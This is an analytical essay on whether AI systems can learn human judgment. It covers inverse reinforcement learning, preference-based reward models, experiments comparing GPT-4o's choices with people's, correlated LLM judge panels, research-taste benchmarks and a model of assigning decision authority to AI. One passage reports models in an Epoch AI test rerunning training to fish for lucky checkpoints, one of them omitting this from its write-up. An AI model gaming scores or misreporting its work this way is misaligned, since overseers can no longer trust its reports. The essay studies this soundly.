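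People can also learn payoffs from experience. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, model a decision-maker who learns the payoffs in a state only by experiencing it. The decision-maker may learn that the same action is best in every state, in which case predictions lose their value. This limits what a seller of predictions can charge buyers who won't commit in advance.

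### Inferring payoffs from behaviour

Computer scientists call the general method inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each state, and the software searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Economists call this reward function u. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists have been solving almost the same problem since the 1980s, with almost the same mathematics.

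A typical algorithm begins with a guess at the payoffs, works out how someone with those payoffs would behave, and compares the result with the record. If the guess produces routes with fewer hills than real drivers choose, the algorithm reduces the penalty on hills and tries again. Because people are inconsistent, both fields usually assume that they choose better actions more often, not always:

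P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, including its later consequences, and the sum is over all available actions a′. A larger σ makes choices more random.

Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps application that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips. The model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They also cite 2008 work in which Brian Ziebart and colleagues inferred the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths in data they had held back. The limits that Agrawal and colleagues described in 2019 were already out of date, because the streets of Pittsburgh are not a closed environment.

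With only two options, the formula becomes simpler. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options and σ is 1,

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])).

Equal scores give a 50 percent probability that people choose A over B, a lead of 1 for A gives 73 percent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 percent. The formula also works backwards, so if people choose A 80 percent of the time, A's lead is about 1.39.

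Developers train language models on human preferences. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that differences in score match the recorded choices. Next, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because the reward model is built to predict human judgments, judging becomes a prediction problem for the software.

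How well software predicts payoffs still depends on how well it predicts the state. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) applies the logistic formula to cases where the software cannot observe the state directly. Errors in its estimate of the state then affect the payoffs it learns.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that a reward model cannot determine both an answer's average score and the spread around it from comparisons alone. A model that doubled every average and every spread, for example, would predict exactly the same choices. The paper solves this by adding two "anchors", which record how likely an answer is to clear a fixed standard. A comparison can show that one draft contract is better than another, but a law firm also needs to know whether the better one is good enough to send.

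### The same behaviour with different payoffs

The bank's estimate of 23 to 41 assumed that the employee accepted the software's 20 percent chance of fraud. Suppose the employee recognised the hotel where the customer stays every year and put the chance at 2 percent. Approving is then right even if a wrongful refusal costs only 10, so the bank can't infer the cost from the override. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are accurate, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

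Even if the beliefs are known, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust demonstrate this by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people choose it. This reward fits the recorded choices perfectly but is generally not the true one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that any behaviour in which every action has a chance of occurring has a reward function that explains it, but this function need not be the person's own.

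A wrong reward function may do no harm until circumstances change. Software that learned to drive in a city may have learned a reward that mixes what drivers want with how city traffic moves, and so may drive badly in the countryside. Rawat and Rust describe a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. An algorithm that had imitated the original behaviour failed completely, while one that had separated the reward from the ant's circumstances found a new way to crawl. Researchers can often separate the two by observing people in sufficiently different environments, or by fixing one payoff in advance, such as zero for a reader who gives up on a serial.

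These remedies assume that people pursue their goals reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Even an observer who can predict every decision the bank employee will ever make could explain them in any of these ways:

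- The employee wants exactly what their decisions bring about and chooses perfectly.
- The employee wants the opposite and always picks the worst available action.
- The employee wants nothing in particular and acts out of habit.

More data of the same kind cannot help, since each explanation already fits everything. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so the true account and its opposite are about equally simple. The three explanations above are probably simpler than the truth, because a realistic account has to include the details of human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Without further assumptions, whatever the software does, there is a possible reward function under which its loss is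 at least half the worst possible loss.

The proof that goals and their opposites fit the same behaviour equally well is straightforward. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is more complex, but their support for this is mostly qualitative. They don't conclude that inference is hopeless, since people work out what others want all the time. They argue that people can do this because they share "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake. Behaviour alone does not supply these assumptions. Software might learn many of them from what people write about one another's mistakes, but treating such remarks as evidence is itself an assumption.

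The identification problem only partly protects human judgment from automation. For k to rise, the software needs only the best action in a familiar state, and it can get that by copying a good employee without learning the payoffs. The problem becomes serious when the bank wants the software to act in states that no employee has judged, or to do better than its employees.

### Limits on what software can learn

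Other proposed limits concern the supply of data. Agrawal and colleagues first cite rare events, such as presidential elections, which happen only every four years. But an event that one organization rarely sees may occur often across many organizations. Suppose a bank flags 100,000 payments a year, and software needs 50 recorded decisions to learn what to do in a given state. If the state occurs once in 10,000 flagged payments, the bank needs five years to collect 50 decisions. A supplier that pools the records of 100 such banks needs 18 days, provided the banks have similar payoffs. Pooling does not help with events that are rare everywhere, such as financial crises, but people have little experience of those either. In the Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb classed the failure to foresee such events as a failure of prediction, and judgment as deciding whether they matter enough to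 prepare for.

Privacy is another limit in the 2018 paper, because human judgment has to fill the gap if people refuse to give information to machines. This works only if they give it to a person instead. A customer may tell a branch manager about a divorce but never type it into an app, which gives the manager an advantage over the software. If the customer tells nobody, the manager has no such advantage.

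Workers may also sabotage the training of the software that would replace them. Agrawal and colleagues infer this from workers' incentives and give no evidence that it happens. An individual would gain little from sabotage. The software learns from workers' decisions, so a bank employee can mislead it only by making bad decisions, and may be blamed for them. In a team of 1,000 with equal workloads, one saboteur would spoil only 0.1 percent of the records and still lose the job. A union or profession that controlled access to the records would have much more power to slow automation.

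One of two limits Goldfarb added in the interview is that tastes change. Most methods handle this poorly because they assume that a person follows the same rule throughout. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a related difficulty, in which the person is still learning. If a trainee at the bank approves fewer payments in the second month, the trainee may have become more cautious or just more competent, and the two explanations imply different payoffs. Newer data would help in both cases, but if customers' tastes have changed, the bank can record their reactions directly instead of relying on employees to guess them.

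The other limit is that nobody observes what would have happened under a different decision. When the bank refuses a payment, it never finds out whether the payment was good. It could approve some of these payments at random to find out. At a 20 percent chance of fraud and the original payoffs, each trial would cost 10.4 on average, so 1,000 trials would cost 10,400. Where experiments are impossible, learning judgment requires a model of why people act as they do. Fradkin objected that people have the same problem, and Goldfarb agreed. Rawat and Rust cite two studies that give some evidence that models of this kind work. In both, researchers estimated people's preferences from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

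The software can also change the behaviour it learned from. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, points out that fraudsters will adapt to a new detection system, and that no data can exist on how they behave under a system nobody has yet introduced. Prat again proposes a model, here of how the fraudsters would respond, which the bank's own staff would need just as much as the software.

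### Can data solve the problem of judgment?

Prat draws the stronger conclusion that judgment is a different kind of problem from prediction and "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". For example, a university can predict applicants' grades without knowing the effect of good grades on its long-term goals. Prat recommends theory and qualitative research for such questions.

In the 2026 Justified Posteriors interview, Goldfarb took the opposite position, that enough data would make judgment predictable. He credited this idea to Prat, but it does not appear in Prat's printed comment. It is much closer to what Goldfarb, Agrawal and Gans wrote about overrides in 2018.

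The two positions can be reconciled because they concern different targets. Goldfarb is talking about predicting what a person would decide, and past decisions are good evidence for that. Prat is talking about a decision's long-run effect on an organisation, which past decisions may not reveal, however many there are. If a bank's employees have always underestimated the harm of insulting a customer, software could predict their decisions perfectly and reproduce the same error.

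Prat's target is closer to the definition of judgment in the economic models, where people discover the true payoffs. Goldfarb's position is more relevant to forecasting jobs, because an employer who replaces an employee with software needs it to do only as well as the employee, who may not know the long-run payoffs either. Prat's argument doesn't require a person to do the theoretical work. Fradkin suggested in the interview that current AI models may already have some of this judgment, which researchers can measure.

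### If all judgment were predictable

In his limiting case, Goldfarb assumed that machines exist to serve human goals, and argued that they would still need people in order to know what people want. That need does not guarantee people a role in making decisions. A person can be a source of information about their own wants without deciding anything, as shoppers are when a supermarket studies their receipts.

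Somebody would still have to set the objective. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions, and that some people revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. Software that predicted people perfectly would therefore predict different answers depending on how the questions were asked, and finding out a payoff would not settle which answer should count. If a bank's employees are lenient with elderly customers at some cost to the bank, the software can predict this leniency exactly, but the bank has to decide whether to correct it as an error or adopt it as policy.

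The right to revise the objective would also matter, because even an accurate forecast of a board's decision is not the decision itself. There is also a practical reason to keep using that right. Once k equals N, nobody overrules the software, so the record of human decisions stops growing and no override will reveal a later change in people's values. To detect such changes, the bank could have employees judge one payment in every hundred. In the ten-state example, sending a payment to an employee instead of letting the software decide costs 0.8, so this would cost an average of 0.008 per payment.

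A firm that buys its software has to decide on its objective before it chooses a vendor. Goldfarb warned in the Justified Posteriors interview that choosing a vendor means delegating one's sense of what matters, and that vendors will persuade firms without clear goals to adopt the vendors' goals. Setting objectives would not employ many people. A bank's directors, for example, can decide in an afternoon whether a customer's embarrassment at the till should count, and software can apply their answer to millions of payments.

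## How well current AI systems make judgments

Researchers use two methods to test how well AI systems make judgments. Some compare a system's choices with people's choices, which shows how well the system can predict what a person would decide. Others carry out the system's choices and score the results, which comes closer to testing whether the system can find the true payoffs.

### Choosing on a person's behalf

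People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so no software can predict them perfectly. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee but picks coffee one time in ten. Any two of their answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and software that always predicts tea will be right 90 percent of the time. An accuracy of 80 percent would therefore be good for this person but poor for someone who always makes the same choice.

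He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, compared people's choices with those that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made for a user it knew nothing about. In January 2025, they recruited 300 people in the United States to make nine choices involving tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. GPT-4o faced the same problems, but it was told to choose for a busy user and had no opportunity to reason before answering. The participants then predicted GPT-4o's average choices and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent.

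| Problem | People's average choice | People's average prediction of GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, but the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of getting back 3 times the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet, out of 200, on a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
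| Tokens wanted in 60 days in place of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

GPT-4o made more generous and more patient choices than people did, and its bets followed the odds more closely. When the average return on each token bet rose from 1.05 tokens in the first lottery to 1.25 in the second, GPT-4o raised its bet from 12 to 62 percent of the tokens available, while people raised theirs only from 32 to 46 percent.

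GPT-4o's objective on the user's behalf is unclear. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives up 10 tokens and the other player gains 20, whatever the other player does. GPT-4o cooperated only one time in ten, although it gave away 64 of 100 tokens at the same rate of exchange in the second row of the table. A preference for equal shares could explain both choices if GPT-4o expected the other player to defect. Setting the objective includes deciding how much a stranger's tokens should count. The instructions didn't specify this, so GPT-4o in effect decided it for the user, and differently from how most users would have.

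Most of the problems have no answer that is correct for everyone, so a good choice is one that suits the user. An exception is a game in which the player who guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins 5,000 tokens. People guessed 51 on average, which made the winning number about 34. GPT-4o guessed 24 on average, which was closer. The objective in this game was clear, and a user would have been better off with software that didn't imitate people.

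The data also allow a rough estimate of how much an AI system would gain from knowing its user. If GPT-4o gave 49 tokens on behalf of every participant in the first game, the average squared difference from what each participant gave would be about 1,129. Of this, 470 comes from GPT-4o being more generous than the average person, and 659 from people differing from the average. Some of the 659 reflects inconsistency in each person's choices. He and colleagues re-estimated one of their results using only the part of each person's gift that their gifts in similar games could predict, and the change in the estimate suggests that about 16 percent of the variation in gifts was noise. On these figures, knowing what people in general want would remove 42 percent of the error, knowing the individual would remove another 49 percent, and nothing could remove the remaining 9 percent. The split between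 individual taste and noise is approximate because the experiment was not designed to measure it.

### Foreseeing what the machine will choose

The participants expected GPT-4o to make choices similar to people's. In all nine problems, their average prediction was far closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. In the first lottery, they expected GPT-4o to bet slightly more than people do, but it bet much less.

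Each participant also expected GPT-4o to share their own tastes. Someone who gave 10 tokens more than average in the first game predicted that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. Generous people also predicted more generosity in a version of the game they had not played, so they were not just repeating answers they remembered. People who used AI more often were no better at predicting its choices. In a second experiment, 300 new participants predicted the choices of other people and projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

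He and colleagues use a simple model to show why these errors lead people to delegate too much. A user faces a decision without knowing its details. The user can look into it at a cost c, make a standard choice without looking, or hand the decision to an AI system for free. The loss from any choice is the squared distance from what would have been best for this user. The AI knows the details but misses by b, its bias relative to people in general, and by θ, the amount by which this user's tastes differ from the average. If the bias averages out to zero across decisions, the expected loss from delegating is

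E[b²] + θ².

The user, however, expects a loss of

r²E[b²] + (1 − ρ)²θ².

Here, r is the share of the AI's bias that the user anticipates, and ρ is how far the user projects their own tastes onto the AI. A user with correct beliefs has r = 1 and ρ = 0. In the experiment, r was between 0.08 and 0.20. ρ was 0.15 in the prisoner's dilemma and between 0.35 and 0.49 in every other problem.

Suppose r = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, the average squared bias is 9, and the user's tastes differ from the average by 2. The user would lose 3 by looking into the decision and 10 on average by making the standard choice without looking. They expect to lose only 1.8 by delegating to the AI (0.04 × 9 + 0.36 × 4), so they delegate. They actually lose 13, which is more than they would have lost without the AI, even if they had made the standard choice.

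A better AI system can make this user worse off. Leaving aside differences in taste, if the squared bias is 260, the user expects to lose 10.4 by delegating and at most 10 by looking into the decision themselves, so they don't delegate. If developers reduce the squared bias to 240, the user expects to lose only 9.6 by delegating, and delegates whenever they would lose more than that by looking into the decision. They then lose 240 on those decisions instead of at most 10. For a similar reason, people with very unusual tastes can do better than people with moderately unusual ones. They realise that the AI won't choose what they want, so they decide for themselves.

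Models newer than GPT-4o may choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto a model will last longer, because people with different tastes expect different choices from the same model and can't all be right. An assistant with detailed information about its user would make θ smaller and so reduce the harm. Feedback might also help. The participants never saw GPT-4o's choices during the experiment, but someone whose assistant keeps buying the wrong groceries will notice.

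### Grading work against a standard

If people can't foresee an AI system's choices, they could have other AI systems check those choices. Developers already use language models as "judges" to grade the output of other models, and some let a panel of judges vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how much a panel adds. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

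In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. Individual judges were right between 64 and 72 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94 percent of the time. It was actually right 72 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as the best single judge.

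The vote helped so little because the judges made the same mistakes. Kohli converts the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to n = 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9 percent of the time.

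| Task (1,000 items each) | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences relate, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| How two sentences relate, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| Which of two hypotheses is more plausible | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

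Using AI judges from different companies didn't make their errors independent. The most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69 percent. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, apart from one unstable method. A firm could use only the best judge, but it would need a set of correct answers to identify that judge.

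Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three language tasks. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the answer most people gave was treated as correct. If the models shared a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence that most annotators rejected, that reading would count as a shared error. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since the panel of models was worth only 2.67 votes on the sentences where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

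The judges did not set the objective in any of these tests. Deciding how two sentences relate is closer to prediction than to judgment. Choosing the better of two answers is a simple case of finding payoffs, and the panel did this well, but its accuracy score counts every error equally. A bank using such a panel to review its decisions would care much more about some errors than others.

*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) describes a study in which Addis and colleagues had ChatGPT repeatedly grade creative work by people and compared its scores with those of human experts. ChatGPT was about as internally consistent as the experts, but its scores differed from theirs in level and spread. A grader like this may rank entries well but still misjudge which ones are good enough to accept.

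Agreement with experts is harder to achieve when the experts disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the final 92 comparisons include only strong preferences. Human agreement on these comparisons is an estimated 77 percent. Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in 2026, scored 60 percent, where guessing would score 50. With 92 comparisons, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 did clearly worse than the researchers and may have done little better than guessing.

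*TASTE* measures whether a model can predict what experts think a project is worth. The experts could be wrong, and the benchmark does not check their judgments by carrying out any of the proposals.

### Choosing what to try next

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored AI systems on the results of their choices in eight research tasks, such as selecting data to train a language model. The system being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI model, the same for everyone, wrote the code. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip. The standard for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments.

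The main measure is how much computing time a system needs to reach a given score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it would need about 17 hours to match a result that took them 40. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied widely between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring computing time, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

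In most of these attempts, the system had to identify what to try next, which is closer to what Agrawal and colleagues call opportunity judgment. It didn't have to work out what a result was worth, because it could have each one scored. Identifying what to try next is partly ordinary prediction, since a researcher who can foresee an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it. In a separate test of predicting experiments' scores, the best models had closed about half the gap between a naive forecast and the best forecast that random variation allows.

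Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to testing payoffs when they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. An earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data and often got a misleading picture of its progress. Evidently, newer models can try to find payoffs without being told them, and they do so better than older ones.

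A test by the research group Epoch AI produced a much less favourable result. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report that the group gave the models GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The group compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 percent after accounting for slower training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

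Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. Owen and Bye can't tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Whatever the cause, the models pursued a higher reported score when they had been told to find a better method, so a person had to check everything.

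Several differences help explain why the two tests disagree. *TasteVal* gives quick, reliable feedback and rewards steady improvement, while Epoch AI's test required a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no components that were new to the research literature. It found none in the human submissions either, so experts with 40 hours of computing time didn't need to invent anything to do well. Epoch AI also compared the models with a single published success, which leaves out any researchers who tried to invent such a method and failed. Finally, the best model in *TasteVal* is newer than the two that Epoch AI gave the main test.

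The tests agree that AI systems are still worse than people at telling whether a result means anything, which is a prediction problem in the economists' terms. The strongest human experts in *TasteVal* first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, a later version of Fable 5, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Neither test covers the choice of which problem to work on. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and warn that progress on this part of research may be slower. It may also be harder to measure. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its developers distinguished easy-to-verify research from hard-to-verify research, and thought it unclear whether improvement on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others.

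### The dispute over what is scarce

In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lovén (2026) argues that judgment is no longer the scarce complement to cheap prediction. A model that ranks job applicants, drafts a diagnosis or reviews a scientific paper produces what Lovén calls "competent-looking judgment" at almost no cost per case. Courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to produce judgment, so they now compete with these models.

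Lovén names four things that become scarce instead. Verified signal means claims that somebody has checked. Legitimacy is the social authority that makes people accept a ruling. Provenance is a record of which people and models contributed to a piece of work. Integration capacity is how much delegated judgment a community will tolerate before it stops treating an institution's output as authoritative.

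The argument about verification is the best supported. Institutions used to rely on competent-looking work usually being competent. AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of checking it, as the write-ups in Epoch AI's test illustrate. Kohli's results suggest that adding more AI judges won't close this gap. Lovén offers no measurements for the other three, and much of the argument depends on the term "competent-looking". *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026), which applies the same scheme to science, concedes that what AI systems produce is "not yet reliable judgment". It adds that AI competes with universities and journals only if people come to accept its output as judgment.

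West and Cosimano reach nearly the opposite conclusion in a 2026 working paper on what they call judgment cost theory. According to Hill's summary, they define the cost of judgment in terms of accountable action under uncertainty that nobody can remove, and argue that such judgment becomes relatively scarcer as prediction gets cheaper. A better score on *TasteVal* would not refute this, because their claim is about who is accountable for a decision. A bank can get a model's opinion on a loan for less than a cent, but if the loan goes bad, the regulator will want to know which person or firm was responsible.

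Hill argues that the two sides are talking about different activities, and that the cost of one can fall without the others becoming cheaper. Evaluation means assessing something against a criterion, such as whether a loan application meets the bank's rules. Organisational judgment means deciding which considerations matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation means deciding that the grounds are good enough to commit the organisation. On this view, Lovén is right that evaluation is becoming cheap, and West and Cosimano can also be right that accountable commitment is not.

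In the terms of the economic models, Hill's evaluation covers the part of finding payoffs that someone can reduce to a criterion, while organisational judgment includes setting the objective. The experiments support only the claim about evaluation, and only in part. Researchers chose the standard in Kohli's tests and the goal in *TasteVal*, so success there doesn't show that AI can choose standards or goals well. The only case in which a model had to fill in part of an objective was GPT-4o's gifts to strangers, and it did so differently from most people. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single old model, and it doesn't show whether a model could help people think through what they want.

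Cheap evaluation could create more work for people. Hill takes this idea from Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI designed to make simple, structured decisions quickly and cheaply. The company named it after William Stanley Jevons, the economist associated with the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase total use of it. Suppose a bank's staff check 1,000 of its 10,000 daily payments and refer 5 percent of those to a specialist, who gets 50 referrals. If software checks all 10,000 and refers only 2 percent, the specialist gets 200. Hill presents this as a hypothesis and lists conditions under which it would fail, for example if the extra checks are not worth much or if setting them up costs more than running them.

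More checks also can't restore information the software never received. In an earlier paper, *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, Hill (2026) describes how an analyst's careful assessment can pass through an AI summary and a manager's briefing before an executive approves it. An important assumption can disappear along the way even if each step is done competently. If the analyst wrote that a loan is safe provided the borrower keeps its largest customer, and the summary says only that the loan is safe, nine judges reading the summary will have no reason to ask about the customer.

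## When a firm gains from letting AI make the final decision

A firm may do better to leave an employee in charge even if an AI system judges better, because people with the final say have more reason to make an effort. It may also do better to put a weaker AI system in charge if the employee's goals differ from the firm's. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) weigh these two considerations in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, using a model adapted from Aghion and Tirole's work on formal and real authority. In the model, a principal, such as a firm, gives the right to decide either to a human agent, such as an employee, or to an AI system.

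### Filling a vacancy

In one of the paper's examples, a firm has a vacancy, and a manager and an AI system can each look for a suitable candidate. One candidate is the best for the firm. Another is the manager's favourite, perhaps because they would get on well. The others would be so bad for both the firm and the manager that hiring nobody is better than picking at random.

| Choice | Worth to the firm | Worth to the manager |
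|---|---|---|
| The firm's favourite | B | βb |
| The manager's favourite | αB | b |
| Anyone else | a large loss | a large loss |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

The parameters α and β, each greater than 0 and at most 1, measure how well the firm's and the manager's interests align. If the manager's favourite gets the job, the firm gets a share α of its best possible result. If the firm's favourite gets it, the manager gets a share β of their own best possible result.

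At first, nobody knows which candidate is which. The manager finds out with probability e, which rises with effort, at a personal cost of g(e). The AI finds out with probability E at no extra cost and always picks the firm's favourite. It does some of what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, because it works out what each choice is worth. Athey and colleagues initially assume that the firm has given it the right objective.

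The firm decides who has the final say, and the manager then chooses how hard to look, knowing how good the AI is. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports what they found, and the other chooses. If the manager decides, the payoffs are

firm: eαB + (1 − e)EB

manager: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

The manager's favourite gets the job whenever the manager's search succeeds. When it fails, the manager accepts the AI's recommendation, if there is one. If the AI decides, the order is reversed:

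firm: EB + (1 − E)eαB

manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

### Why a better AI weakens the manager's effort

The manager works harder as long as the gain from a slightly better chance of success exceeds the cost. When the manager is in charge, success replaces the AI's recommendation, which is worth Eβb to the manager on average, with a favourite worth b. The manager therefore chooses the effort at which

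g′(e) = (1 − βE)b.

When the AI is in charge, the manager's search matters only if the AI has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The condition becomes

g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

Both right-hand sides fall as E rises, so a better AI reduces the manager's effort under either arrangement. Because β is at most 1, the manager never works less when in charge. A manager in charge works partly to avoid ending up with the firm's favourite. If β is 1, the manager likes that candidate just as much, so having the final say adds no motivation.

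Suppose that effort costs e²/2 and that b = B = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5. The manager's effort is then 1 − βE when the manager is in charge and 1 − E when the AI is.

| AI's success rate, E | Manager's effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides | Manager's effort if the manager decides | Firm's payoff if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
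| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.6875 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.725 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.90 |

Without AI, the manager fills every vacancy with a candidate worth 0.80 to the firm. If the firm lets an AI with a success rate of 0.375 make the final decision, the manager searches less hard and 23 percent of vacancies stay empty. The AI's better choices don't make up for this, and the firm's payoff falls to 0.6875, the lowest for any AI success rate. The payoff returns to 0.80 only when the AI's success rate reaches 0.75.

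The general formula for the firm's payoff when the AI decides is E + α(1 − E)². Its slope in E is 1 − 2α(1 − E), which is never negative if α is 0.5 or less. A firm whose manager makes choices that are bad for it therefore always gains from a better AI. But a firm can lose even if it agrees with its manager about everything (α = 1). Its payoff is then 1 with no AI and 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time. Experiments are needed to test whether people reduce their effort this much in practice.

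### Who should have the final say

Subtracting the firm's payoff when the manager decides from its payoff when the AI decides gives

E[1 − 2α + αβ + (α − β)E].

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.5, this is positive once E exceeds two-thirds. In general, the manager should have the final say over a weak AI only if α(2 − β) is greater than 1. This holds only when the manager's favourites suit the firm fairly well but the manager dislikes the firm's favourites. A low α strengthens the case for AI, which is one reason headquarters may use software to take decisions away from local managers.

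When β = 1, the manager makes the same effort under either arrangement, so the firm loses nothing by letting the AI decide. The benefit of doing so is (1 − α)E(1 − E)B, which is never negative. The paper instead gives (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B, which is the slope of the benefit with respect to E, and concludes that a weaker AI strengthens the case for the manager. With α = 0.8 and E = 0.75, the paper's formula gives −0.1B, while the correct benefit is 0.0375B.

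The paper also derives a condition for favouring the AI, 1 ≥ αβ, which always holds because neither parameter can exceed 1. However, the derivation mistakenly inverts the ratio of the manager's two effort levels. With the correct ratio, the case for AI is stronger when effort responds weakly to incentives, the opposite of what the paper's discussion of this example implies. The error doesn't affect the payoff functions or the result that a better AI can hurt the firm.

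The table also shows that a firm that can do without AI would never combine it with a manager's final say in this example, a result the paper does not mention. The manager already fills every vacancy alone, so an AI adviser would add nothing. The firm would use no AI while E is below 0.75 and give the AI the final decision above that.

### Four kinds of AI

Suppose the manager has less to gain from the job, with b equal to 0.8, and so fills only 80 percent of vacancies without help. Suppose also that the best available AI succeeds half the time.

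| Arrangement | Manager's effort | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| AI decides | 0.4 | 0.66 |
| Manager decides, and the AI recommends the firm's favourite | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Manager decides, and the AI recommends someone the manager dislikes | 0.76 | 0.704 |

In the third row, the manager makes the final decision and the firm gains from improving the AI further. Athey and colleagues call this augmentation AI. Once E passes two-thirds, the firm should let the AI make the final decision, and it still gains from improving the AI. They call this replacement AI, because the manager has less and less to do as E approaches 1.

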